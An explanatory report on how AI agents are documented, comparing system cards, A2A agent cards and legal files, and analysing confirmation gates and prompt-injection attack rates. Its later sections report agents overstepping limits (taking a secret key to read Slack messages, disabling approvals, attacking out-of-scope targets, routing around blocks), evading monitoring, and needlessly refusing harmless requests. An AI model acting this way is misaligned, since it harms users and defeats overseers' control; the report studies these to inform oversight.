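# How AI agents are documented: system cards, agent cards, tool descriptions, traces and legal files

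## What has to be written down about an agent that is not written down about a model?

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out tasks with limited human involvement by acting on other software, for example by opening web pages, editing files, sending messages or filling in forms. It is built around a model, nearly always a large language model, which takes in text or images and produces text. A model by itself changes nothing outside the conversation. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is the instructions, connections and control code that convert its output into actions. Several kinds of document now describe such agents, and the oldest of them began as ways of describing models and the data behind them.

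The scaffold has several parts. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's request. Tools are functions that the model can call by writing a request in a set format; the control code runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. Memory is whatever the agent stores from one run to the next, such as notes or past conversations. Permissions determine which files, accounts and functions the model's requests can reach, and which requests need a person's approval. The place of deployment can also vary, since the same agent can run on a user's laptop, where all of her files are stored, or on an isolated virtual machine in a data centre.

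From here on, this report uses an invented example, an expense agent that works for an employee who travels a lot. It reads her mail to find receipts, opens her company's finance website in a browser where she is already logged in, and fills in and submits a claim for each receipt. It also remembers past claims, so it can reuse last month's cost centre and skip receipts it has already filed. The model may read any email in her inbox, including one from a stranger, and it acts with her authority in the browser. If the same model only answered questions about expense policy in a chat window, a mistake would give her a wrong answer, but a mistake by the expense agent can cost somebody money.

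### What a report on the model leaves open

Changing a single setting can turn one agent into a very different one. Claude Code is Anthropic's command-line agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, places it between levels 1 and 4 on a five-level scale of autonomy, where the user directs the work at level 1 and can only watch at level 5. In plan mode, Claude Code works much like a chatbot. With automatic approval on, it can plan and take a series of steps with different tools without asking anyone. A user can switch between these modes without changing the model, so testing the model alone cannot show which mode is in use.

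*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025), which proposes machine-readable rule files to accompany deployed agents, assumes that two agents on the same model will behave differently under different rules. Staufer and colleagues similarly argue that safety-critical behaviour comes from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model, and they warn regulators and buyers of "false assurance from model-only documentation". They base this argument on how agents are built. Their survey recorded public information and included no experiments, so it cannot show how much of an agent's behaviour each part accounts for.

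Often no single company could write the whole description of an agent. OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a virtual computer within ChatGPT. HubSpot, a maker of business software, supplies the platform for its Breeze agents, but OpenAI supplies the models, and HubSpot's customers configure each agent and choose which actions need approval. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and its customers cannot inspect the model. None of these companies has much control over the outside tools that its agents call.

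Reports on models are still useful. Nearly all the agents in the survey rely on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), and Staufer and colleagues concede that evaluators can therefore concentrate on a handful of models. A weakness in one of these models probably affects many products. Its consequences depend on which tools the agent can use and whether anyone has to approve their use.

Documentation of the whole agent was still rare at the end of 2025, the survey's cutoff. Staufer and colleagues list four of 30 agents as having an agent-specific system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high, because they count only two in a case study in the same paper, and their safety evaluations entry for Claude Code cites a section of the system card for Opus 4.5, which is a model.

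### From datasheets to system cards

Most of these documents go back to three proposals from 2018. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, March 2018) borrowed an idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. It proposed a set of questions about a dataset: why it exists, what it contains, how its makers collected and cleaned it, what it is fit for and who maintains it. The datasheet is mainly for two groups. The dataset's makers should think through each answer as they work, which is why Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the sheet. Prospective users need the answers to decide whether the data suits them.

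Gebru and colleagues also noted limits that matter for agents. They wrote that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, and that electronic components end up in systems whose behaviour may be far removed from the role of any one part.

In August, IBM researchers Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) proposed in *FactSheets* a document about the finished AI service that customers use. A speech translation service, for example, may chain together models for recognising, translating and synthesising speech, and a report on each model would not tell the customer how well the whole service works. They argued that a system made of safe components may be unsafe, and that it may be possible to build a safe system from unsafe ones. They based their proposal on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document common in telecommunications and transport, in which a supplier vouches for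 its own product using its own tests. Because suppliers could choose flattering test conditions, they wanted standard metrics precise enough for customers to reproduce the results, which they hoped would make compulsory third-party testing unnecessary.

In October 2018, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues) proposed the format that spread furthest, a record of one or two pages to accompany every released model. A model card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The main aim was to reveal failures that an average hides. An audit that Gebru and colleagues cite had found three commercial gender classifiers near perfect on lighter-skinned men, with error rates as high as 33% on darker-skinned women. So a model card breaks results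 down by group and by combinations of groups. Its intended readers range from developers choosing between models to people affected by a model's output. The paper's two worked examples, a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments, only return a score.

Model cards became routine, though many are short. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, found that 67% of the models there had cards. The median card was about 238 words long, well under the one or two pages originally proposed.

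System cards appeared at Meta in February 2022. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Procope, Cheema and colleagues observed that a product such as a ranked feed passes content through many models, along with ordinary software and human reviewers, and that a model card covers only one of those models. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gave the example of an image classifier that may help to flag harmful posts in one system and to recommend posts in another. The system card that Procope and colleagues designed opens with a description and a diagram of the components, links to each model's card, and can include a step-by-step walkthrough of one example input. Meta's pilot covered Instagram feed ranking, and Meta (2023) followed it with 22 system cards for Facebook and Instagram. Procope and colleagues expected upkeep to be hard,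 because engineers keep retraining and replacing the component models while people update the cards by hand.

OpenAI used the term differently. Its *GPT-4 System Card*, of March 2023, is a safety report on a newly released language model. It covers the dangers OpenAI looked for, how it measured them, the changes it made to the model, the product's monitoring and usage policies, and its work with outside experts. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, on an image generator released that autumn, credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration. It also lists safeguards outside the image model, such as ChatGPT refusing to write certain prompts. At AI companies, "system card" now roughly means a developer's report, for human readers, on the risks, tests and safeguards of a released model or product. However, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), OpenAI and Meta publish system cards, while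 Google puts comparable material into model cards and separate safety documents for developers.

### Five kinds of document, and two kinds of "agent card"

The documentation proposed in 2018 was meant for people to read. Software also reads agent documentation, because other programs need to find out what an agent can do, and the model inside an agent needs a description of each tool before it can use it. Five kinds of document now serve people and software.

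| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| System card: a report on the risks, tests and safeguards of a released model or product | The developer | Customers, researchers, officials, journalists |
| Research agent card: a documentation template for agents, proposed by researchers | Researchers, or developers who adopt the template | People who compare or oversee agents |
| Descriptor: a machine-readable file on what an agent or tool is and can do | The provider of the agent or tool | Other programs and, for tool descriptions, the model itself |
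| Trace: the ordered record of one agent run, with its model calls, tool calls, results and approvals | Logging software, during the run | Engineers, auditors, incident investigators |
| Legal file: the documentation that a law requires | The company that the law makes responsible | Authorities and, in some cases, customers |

The two most important descriptors are the A2A Agent Card and the tool description. An Agent Card is a file in JSON, a plain-text data format, that an agent uses to describe itself to other programs under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. A tool description explains what a tool does and when to use it, and is included in the model's context, the text the model works from. Many tool descriptions arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that agents use to find and call tools on outside servers. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, 20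 support MCP and six, all business platforms, support A2A. The best-known legal files come from the European Union's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems and a plan for monitoring them once they are on the market.

In this literature, "agent card" refers to two very different kinds of document. Staufer and colleagues use it for the entries in their index, which are profiles of commercial products that researchers filled in by hand for people to read. Software engineers use it for the JSON file of the A2A protocol, which a provider writes about its own agent for other programs to fetch. Below, "A2A Agent Card" always means the JSON file, and "research agent card" always means a template from researchers.

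### Twelve properties for comparing them

This report compares these very different documents on the twelve properties below. The list was made for this comparison and has no official standing. It draws mainly on the 45 fields of the AI Agent Index. The entries on permitted and forbidden actions, monitoring and change management come from the schema in *Policy Cards*, and those on developer, version and contact address come from the model card.

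1. Who is responsible and can be contacted. If the expense agent claims for a trip that never took place, the employee has to know whether to write to the model's developer, the agent's maker or her own IT department.
2. Components and versions. A new model or a reworded system prompt can change how the agent reads a receipt while the product keeps its name.
3. Possible actions. Filing claims is one thing. A browser that can also change the bank account for reimbursements is another.
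4. Permissions and credentials. The agent works inside the employee's logged-in session, so the finance website accepts its clicks as hers.
5. Autonomy and confirmation gates. A confirmation gate is a point at which the agent must ask the user before it acts. She should know whether one stands before every submission, or only before large ones.
6. Containment. A sandbox (an isolated environment for the agent) or a rule that blocks all sites except the mail server and the finance website limits the damage when something else goes wrong.
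7. Stopping and undoing. A stop button helps halfway through a batch of forty claims, but it does not withdraw the twenty already submitted.
8. Memory and data access. Her mailbox holds medical letters as well as receipts, and a wrong cost centre in the agent's memory will turn up in every later claim.
9. Resistance to prompt injection, that is, to instructions hidden in content that the agent reads. Anyone with her address can send an "invoice" whose small print directs the agent to forward her mail.
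10. Measured errors and actions beyond the request. She would want to know how often the agent misreads an amount, and how often it does something nobody asked for, such as deleting an old claim to clear a warning about duplicates.
11. Monitoring and logging. When the accounts department queries a claim three months later, someone has to work out which email it came from and who approved it.
12. Known incidents and limits. If the agent has stumbled over foreign currencies before, an employee with Swiss receipts should be able to find that out in advance.

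The list goes beyond the Index in two places. Staufer and colleagues treat prompt injection as one guardrail among several, but it has its own line here because the security incidents they found were concentrated in browser agents and related to prompt injection. They also ask whether a user can stop an agent, but have no field for whether she can reverse what it has done, so the list adds one. Ferreira (2026), in *Knowledge Cards*, would add a separate, expert-approved record of the knowledge an agent reasons from. For the expense agent, that would be the company's rules on what counts as an expense. On the present list, a gap in that knowledge would show up only as errors, under property 10.

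The original model card covers the first two of these twelve properties well and, through its performance measures and caveats, helps with the tenth and twelfth. FactSheets went a little further, since Arnold and colleagues wanted suppliers to report how a service stands up to adversarial attacks, a forerunner of property 9. But none of the model card's nine sections prompts a developer to describe credentials, confirmation gates, sandboxes, stop buttons or logs. There was little reason to include these in 2018, because a smile detector has no credentials and takes no actions that might need to be undone.

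## What do the system cards of computer-use and browsing agents report?

In a computer-use agent, the control code sends the model a screenshot, the model proposes an action, such as clicking a certain point or typing text, and the code performs the action and sends back a new screenshot. A browsing agent does the same inside a web browser. This lets the expense agent fill in claims on a finance website designed for people.

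Anthropic released computer use to developers in October 2024. It documented the feature in a small part of its *Model Card Addendum*, a 14-page document that introduces two new models and mostly covers scores in reasoning, coding and vision. The addendum reports a result on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks. The model completed 14.9% of the tasks within 15 steps and 22% within 50, against about 72% for people. These success rates don't distinguish tasks where the agent gave up from those where it deleted the wrong file. Anthropic's safety testers also looked for ways to abuse the feature and named four: creating accounts in bulk, spreading content in bulk, bypassing age checks and abusive form filling. They judged none of these imminent.

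The addendum has no figures on mistakes or confirmations, and Anthropic had no finished agent to test. Willison (2024) explained in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, published on the day of the release, that developers had to supply the computer themselves. Anthropic therefore advised them to use a dedicated virtual machine, limit access to sensitive data, allow only the websites the task needs, and keep a person involved in sensitive tasks. This advice covers permissions, containment and confirmation gates from the list of twelve properties, but a developer could ignore all of it and still be running the model that Anthropic had documented.

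### Operator: the user, the model or the website

OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025 to a limited group of users, worked in a remote browser that OpenAI ran. The *Operator System Card* (2025) therefore covers one product, with its own rules and safeguards.

The rules distinguish tasks, which are what the user wants done, from actions, which are the steps the model takes to do them. Buying shoes, for example, is a task that involves the actions of searching a shop, going to the checkout and paying. OpenAI sorted both tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. The model needs the user's explicit approval to pay, send an email or delete a calendar event, and it is supposed to refuse some tasks outright, such as trading stocks.

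OpenAI then considered who might be at fault when something goes wrong. The user might ask for something harmful, the model might make a harmful mistake, or the website might be hostile. With the expense agent, the employee might try to claim for a dinner that never happened, the agent might type 4,100 where the receipt has 410, or a fake invoice might contain hidden instructions. It helps to keep these cases apart because requiring the employee's approval can catch the mistyped amount but won't stop the employee from claiming for the invented dinner.

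OpenAI trained Operator to refuse harmful requests, and it refused 97% of harmful agent tasks in an internal test. But it also refused needlessly more often than GPT-4o, the model OpenAI built it on. On a set of chat prompts that includes harmless ones, Operator passed 55% of the checks for needless refusal and GPT-4o passed 90%. To defend against hostile websites, OpenAI used training and a separate monitor that pauses the agent when it flags a possible prompt injection. Outside testers from twenty countries also attacked the system, but OpenAI told them to avoid real harm, so they sometimes used mock websites and emails. OpenAI concedes that their findings may understate the worst case.

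To measure the model's own mistakes, OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 prompts similar to the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order.

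A hundred prompts is a small sample. Even if they represent real use fairly and each ran once, the true error rate could be between about 8% and 21%, and the rate of serious errors between about 2% and 11%. The count is still useful to customers because it covers ordinary errors on ordinary tasks. OpenAI did not publish a new count for either of Operator's successors, o3 Operator and ChatGPT Agent.

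### What 92% recall leaves out

OpenAI's main remedy for mistakes was the confirmation gate. It tested the gate on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action and reported an average recall of 92%. The Operator card defines this as "the fraction of the time a confirmation is needed", which is garbled, since it would describe how common risky actions are. In the usual sense of the word, the calculation is:

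recall = risky actions before which the agent asked ÷ all risky actions before which it should have asked

OpenAI's agent went ahead without asking in roughly one case in twelve. This overall figure may hide categories with much lower recall. If OpenAI averaged over its 20 categories, recall could have been only 45% in one of them while averaging 94.5% in the other nineteen. OpenAI did not publish results for each category, although the original model card was mainly meant to expose failures that an average hides.

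Recall also doesn't account for needless questions, so an agent that asks permission before every click has a recall of 100%. OpenAI measured both missed and needless refusals, as the 55% shows, but for confirmations it left out precision, the share of the agent's questions that were necessary. Needless questions matter because people tire of being asked. If the expense agent asks before opening each of forty emails, the employee will probably be clicking "yes" without reading by the time it asks whether to submit a claim for the wrong amount.

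OpenAI also wrote that confirmations reduced the risk from model mistakes "by approximately 90%", but gave no method. The figure is suspiciously close to the 92% recall. A confirmation can prevent a mistake only if the agent asks for it and the user then notices the mistake. At 92% recall, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they were asked to confirm to reduce the risk by 90%. If they caught 70%, the reduction would be about 64%. The 13 errors and the 607 tasks also come from different test sets, so readers can't derive one figure from the other. The 90% is best read as an estimate of what confirmations could do with a very attentive user.

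Operator had two further safeguards. It refused certain high-risk tasks, such as bank transactions, with a recall of 94% on a set of synthetic examples. On sensitive sites, such as email services, it went into watch mode, which pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. The card gives no test results for watch mode. Watch mode can detect that a user is present, but not that she is paying attention. It would also make the expense agent much less useful, since the employee would have to watch it read her email.

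### Two successors and a moving test

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the model inside Operator with one from its newer o3 family and documented the change in a five-page addendum (OpenAI, 2025). The version for outside developers stayed on the old model. When OpenAI reran its confirmation test, the new model scored 94% and asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the set. Needless refusals fell from 30% to 13%. OpenAI could not run one of its newer privacy tests on the old Operator because its testing infrastructure no longer supported that model.

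ChatGPT Agent followed in July 2025. It combined Operator's browser with a research tool, a terminal for running code and connections to outside data such as Google Drive. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the confirmation results for both earlier versions differ from the ones OpenAI had first published:

| Agent | Confirmation recall in its own card | Recall in the ChatGPT Agent card | Recall on financial transactions, own card |
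|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (GPT-4o) | 92% | 90.8% | No separate figure |
| o3 Operator | 94% | 92.1% | 100% |
| ChatGPT Agent | 91.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |

OpenAI does not explain the change, but it warns that 91.0% is an underestimate because a large share of the apparent failures were errors in the test. Each of the two Operators' results changed by more than a point between documents, so the 1.3 points separating the best and worst agents in the later one are too few to rank them.

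The results for critical actions are more informative. They were 100% for changing permissions on documents, 99.9% for high-stakes messages and 100% for financial transactions. OpenAI did not publish the number of tests, but a result of 99.9% requires at least several hundred if it is a simple percentage of tests. Other results in the same card come from only a few cases. The agent passed all eight tasks in which it might share sensitive data by mistake, but an agent that fails nearly a third of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all eight.

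OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent with three limits. It switched off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker could not use prompt injection to extract stored information. The terminal could only fetch images and certain datasets from the network. Watch mode came on when the agent used the visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the run. OpenAI said it might revisit all three, so later readers cannot assume they still apply.

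The new agent did clearly worse than its predecessor on one safety test. It refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 98% for o3 Operator and 92% for the original Operator. It also did slightly worse than o3 Operator on confirmations and on two tests of data theft through prompt injection. When the agent fails to refuse a transfer, other safeguards may still stop it, since the agent should ask for confirmation and watch mode should be on. But OpenAI published separate results for refusals and confirmations and none for all the safeguards together, so readers cannot work out how often a transfer would get past all of them.

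### Google's card has no safety figures

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025), a shorter document about its browsing model, names three kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended failures such as clicking the wrong button, and the release of sensitive or harmful information. It lists prompt injection under deliberate misuse, so it separates hostile users from hostile websites less clearly than OpenAI did.

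The safeguards are similar to OpenAI's. Google DeepMind trained the model to ask before high-stakes actions when the developer's instructions tell it to, and a monitoring system can also require a confirmation. But an outside developer builds the agent and decides how the question is shown to a person. Google's terms forbid developers to bypass a required confirmation. The card gives no figures for how often the model asks, errs or refuses. Google DeepMind refers readers to its evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the underlying general model, for safety results. It also declared the new model out of scope for its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's procedure for severe risks, reasoning that the model can only control browser and mobile interfaces.

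On WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on websites, OpenAI's computer-using agent scored 87.0% on the official leaderboard but 61.0% in a test by Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for agents. Google's model dropped from 88.9% to 79.9%. Google DeepMind explained that it published *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) because such results are sensitive to the agent's environment and system instructions. There is no reason to think that safety results are less sensitive, but they rarely come with a similar document.

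Google's developer documentation, *Computer use*, now lists safety policies that developers can adjust and a scan for hidden instructions that they have to turn on. Two agents built on the same Gemini model can therefore have different safeguards, and no card from Google could describe both.

### From one product to one model

In June 2026, Google made computer use a built-in tool of its main Flash model (Quiros, 2026, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*). Before that, it had been available only in the separate Gemini 2.5 model. When a general model can operate a computer, its agent tests go into that model's card, because there is no separate computer-use model to document.

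OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is a long report on a general-purpose model, with sections on health advice, teenagers, factual errors and resistance to misuse. Agents come up throughout, and part of the alignment section covers the kind of office and browser work that Operator did.

That part has the best evidence so far on what a confirmation gate achieves. OpenAI put its models into simulated email, messaging, sales and project-management software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted how often they did something harmful. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without its confirmation policy, the part of the agent's instructions that tells the model when to stop and ask. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor.

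| Share of tests with a harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| All kinds, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data disclosure, without the policy | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Data disclosure, with the policy | 8.8% | 4.5% |

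Changing Sol's instructions, with the model unchanged, cut harmful outcomes by about 57%. This is direct evidence that the scaffold affects an agent's safety, as Staufer and colleagues had argued. OpenAI had claimed a much larger reduction, 90%, for Operator, but the Sol tests are harder and measure a different thing. Changing the instructions helped Astra little overall, apparently because training had already made the model cautious, and Astra's rate of data disclosure did not improve. OpenAI does not report the number of tests behind these rates, so small differences between them may be noise.

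The card also reports OpenAI's test of whether a second model, reading an agent's reasoning, could tell if the agent had acted without the consent it needed. When staff reviewed the misses for Astra, they found that most were disagreements between the second model and the grader, sometimes over which file operation had required confirmation. Computing recall requires first deciding which operations needed confirmation.

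### Acting beyond the request

Unlike the Operator card, the Astra card reports several tests of whether an agent keeps going after someone tells it to stop. In one, a reviewing model blocks an action and tells the agent not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In another, the agent meets an obstacle, such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after Astra's training had ended, so Astra cannot have trained on them, and ran them without the safeguards that its products include.

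OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past coding tasks by its own employees, letting each model write the next turn while another model simulated the tools. A monitor then rated the behaviour for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Astra drew 34 flags at that level and Sol drew 73. In one example, an employee asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Another employee wanted an hourly helper to fix failing code checks, and Astra set one up with every available permission and switched off approval for each action.

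The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested Astra, giving it difficult security exercises in a simulated network where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, compared with 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often asked for permission first (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27%), and in some of those cases it recognized in its reasoning that the replies were automated. A recall test like Operator's would score that as a success because Astra did ask.

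These results have a weakness that the Operator tests did not, because the model often suspects that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an evaluation company that had three days with a near-final version, found signs of this in the reasoning of 41% of Astra's runs at a high effort setting. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

That makes it more important to monitor the agent in use. OpenAI now runs a monitor for misaligned behaviour over all of Astra's work with tools, for both outside customers and its own staff. The monitor reads the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it acts), its actions and their results. The card also reports how well monitoring works. Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's, partly because it is shorter. Astra is also better at changing how it writes its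 reasoning when asked. On reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), it followed instructions such as "use only lowercase letters" 61% of the time, against 16% for Sol and under 2% for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI told the model to commit sabotage and hide it, a sensitive monitor with access to everything caught nearly all of it. The monitoring system that OpenAI actually runs sometimes failed to give such cases the top priority that alerts its security team. The unfavourable results are more credible than most of the favourable figures because OpenAI published them while arguing that the model was safe enough to release.

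### Which agent did OpenAI test?

The Astra card has far more about behaviour than the Operator card, but its results are harder to connect to a product customers use because the test setups varied. OpenAI ran the tests on obeying restrictions without its system safeguards, and the tests on deceiving users without the standard instructions it gives the model in its own products. It replayed employees' tasks in Codex, its coding agent, with the real instructions. It ran the workplace tests both with and without the confirmation policy, and mentions only in an appendix that it designed them for ChatGPT Work.

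Suppose the employee's company builds the expense agent on Astra and writes its own instructions. In the table, the rows with the confirmation policy describe OpenAI's default for users, and the other rows describe a model with no such policy, so her agent probably falls between them. She could learn from the ChatGPT Agent card that memory was off, because the card described one product, but Astra's memory, sandbox and approval rules depend on the product around it.

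OpenAI has partly fixed this by including a small product card in the model card. In late September it added an appendix on dots, which are agents that run all the time, each with its own cloud computer and browser. They can contact their users by text message, email or Slack, and they closely resemble the expense agent. Watch mode would be of little use for dots because nobody can watch an agent that works through the night. OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for them and gave it higher priority than in Codex.

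OpenAI also tested behavior that matters only for long-running agents. When a user's permission changed in the middle of a task, dots adapted correctly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which the change was explicit. They did less well at keeping tasks separate. OpenAI flagged moderate overreach, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of samples with five other tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. For the expense agent, which would handle hundreds of claims in one mailbox, that trend is more worrying than any single rate in the main card. OpenAI tested the reviewing model that blocks risky actions on 5,000 real requests by employees as well as on synthetic forbidden ones. The real requests give some measure of needless interruptions, which Operator's recall did not cover.

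In October 2026 Google published an even longer document, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on its new frontier model. It has chapters on safeguards, monitoring, outside testing, and chemical, biological and cyber risks. The report has 217 pages and the separate model card has 14, according to thezvi's blog review *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google's computer-use card from a year earlier contained no safety figures. Google says it monitors Argon's reasoning and actions during a task and can stop the task if the model goes beyond what the user intended, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*.

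More pages did not make the results easy to use. thezvi complains that he could not work out what some scores meant, and that the comparisons switch between two older Gemini models so that Argon always wins. He also notes that Google's model card summarises its red-team results by stating that they "satisfied required launch thresholds". This is one reader's judgement, and he also praises the report's length and Argon's resistance to prompt injection. Operator's 16 pages about a product reported how many errands out of a hundred went wrong and what the errors were. The expense agent's owner would still have trouble finding this in 231 pages about a model. She may not get another document like Operator's soon. In late November 2026, the eight latest entries on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page were nearly all about models, and none of the titles named a browsing agent.

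## Can the prompt-injection figures in different system cards be compared?

Mostly they can't. Two figures are comparable when they come from the same test, and developers keep changing their tests.

To find out how an agent copes with prompt injection, developers plant hidden instructions in test pages, emails and files, and report an attack success rate:

attack success rate = tests in which the agent did what the attacker wanted ÷ all tests

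Some developers instead publish the share of attacks that the agent resisted. Either way, the result depends on what counts as one test, how skilled the attacker is, which kind of work the test covers and which safeguards are on.

### Attempts and scenarios

Suppose testers set up ten scenarios and try 100 versions of an attack in each. If 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the success rate is 5% of attempts. But if all 50 successes are in one scenario, the attacks broke 10% of the scenarios, and if five succeed in each, they broke 100%.

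Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a general model released in July, gives both figures. Attackers targeting its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in a browser without safeguards succeeded in 31.5% of attempts, and at least once in 81 of 129 scenarios (63%). The scenario figure matters more if an attacker can send the expense agent ten fake invoices as easily as one.

The share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios broken at least once can also move in opposite directions. In Anthropic's coding tests, a safeguard that scans incoming content for hidden instructions cut the share of successful attempts against another model, Claude Mythos 5, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios broken at least once rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Both changes may be noise, but a reader who saw only one would get the wrong idea about the other.

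Developers also have to decide how to count attacks that the agent never saw. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, the browser results count only the attacks that the model viewed. For Opus 5, Anthropic chose scenarios in which the model always sees the attack. If testers counted unseen attacks as resisted, an agent that failed to reach the hostile page would look safe.

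Grading also affects the figures. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 63% of the time when attackers had 100 attempts, on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The Opus 4.6 card gives 16.5% for the same model and number of attempts. By then Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors, and Anthropic had stopped reporting attacks by malicious users, so the lower figure doesn't show that the model had improved.

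### How good was the attacker?

Opus 4.5 had reached a 0% attack success rate on Anthropic's desktop test with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts. Gray Swan therefore supplied a stronger attacker, and Anthropic published results for both attackers in the same document. On this test, the old attacker succeeded in 0.29% of attempts against Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, and the new one succeeded in 20.0%, about seventy times as often.

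People may also be weaker attackers than software. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to write attacks and compared its attacks on GPT-5.1 with those of human testers. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. A low success rate from human testers may therefore mean only that they ran out of time or ideas.

Some tests use a fixed list of known attacks, and others use an adaptive attacker, which revises its attack after each failure. Anthropic warns that fixed lists can give a false sense of security, but adaptive tests can also understate the risk. In the Opus 5 coding test, the attacker had practised on earlier models and then attacked the newer ones in the same scenarios, so its 0.56% success rate against Opus 5 may be lower than that of an attacker who had practised on Opus 5. When Anthropic published the card, it was still setting up a bug bounty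 in which outsiders attack the model itself.

### Which work, and with which safeguards?

Without safeguards, attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 in 0.45% of coding attempts, 0.82% of desktop attempts and 29.7% of browser attempts. Each test had its own scenarios and attacker, so these figures don't establish that browsers are more dangerous, though they may be. VentureBeat, a technology news site, described the Opus 4.6 results as what happens when "that same attack" moves from coding, where it never worked, to a desktop, but Anthropic did not run the same attack in both places.

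Anthropic tested Opus 5 in the browser both without safeguards and with auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode combines probes, which scan incoming content, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The test ran inside Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that always uses the probes, even when auto mode is off. Anthropic did not report results for the probes alone, so no browser figure applies to Cowork users without auto mode. An expense agent that the employee's company builds directly on the model may have none of these safeguards. VentureBeat sensibly advises buyers to get written confirmation of which figure applies to their setup.

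Attack success rates also leave out false alarms. OpenAI gave Operator's monitor 77 injection attempts from its testing sessions, and the monitor missed one. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, about 0.34%. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack in normal use, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for every real attack. OpenAI's reported precision of 90% applies to a test set in which attacks were far more common.

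Anthropic faced the same trade-off with Opus 4.6. Its updated browser safeguards raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms in real use, but the share of scenarios in which attackers succeeded rose from 0.26% to 0.77%, or from one to three of 389. The change was probably worthwhile, since false alarms tire users as needless confirmations do. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for auto mode alongside Opus 5's results.

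### The published figures

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models: Sol, the largest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. It reports their resistance to known attacks through search, function calls and connectors, which link a model to outside services. OpenAI added agent tests in August, and the results of those tests below come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). All rates in the table are attack success rates, so lower is better. The Claude results are with extended thinking.

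| Agent or model | Work tested | Size of test | Attacker | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Browser | 31 scenarios | Attacks that had worked on older versions | None; instructions only; final model | 62%; 47%; 23% |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Visual browser, irrelevant instructions | Not published | Cases from red-teaming | Model only | 5% (o3 Operator: 11%) |
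| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Visual browser, data the agent must go and fetch | Not published | Cases from red-teaming | Model only | 33% (o3 Operator: 25%) |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Desktop | 200 attempts per scenario | Adaptive | Off; on | Attempts: 17.8%; 9.7%. Scenarios: 78.6%; 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Browser | 389 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Adaptive | Off | Attempts: 0.29%. Scenarios: 2.06% |
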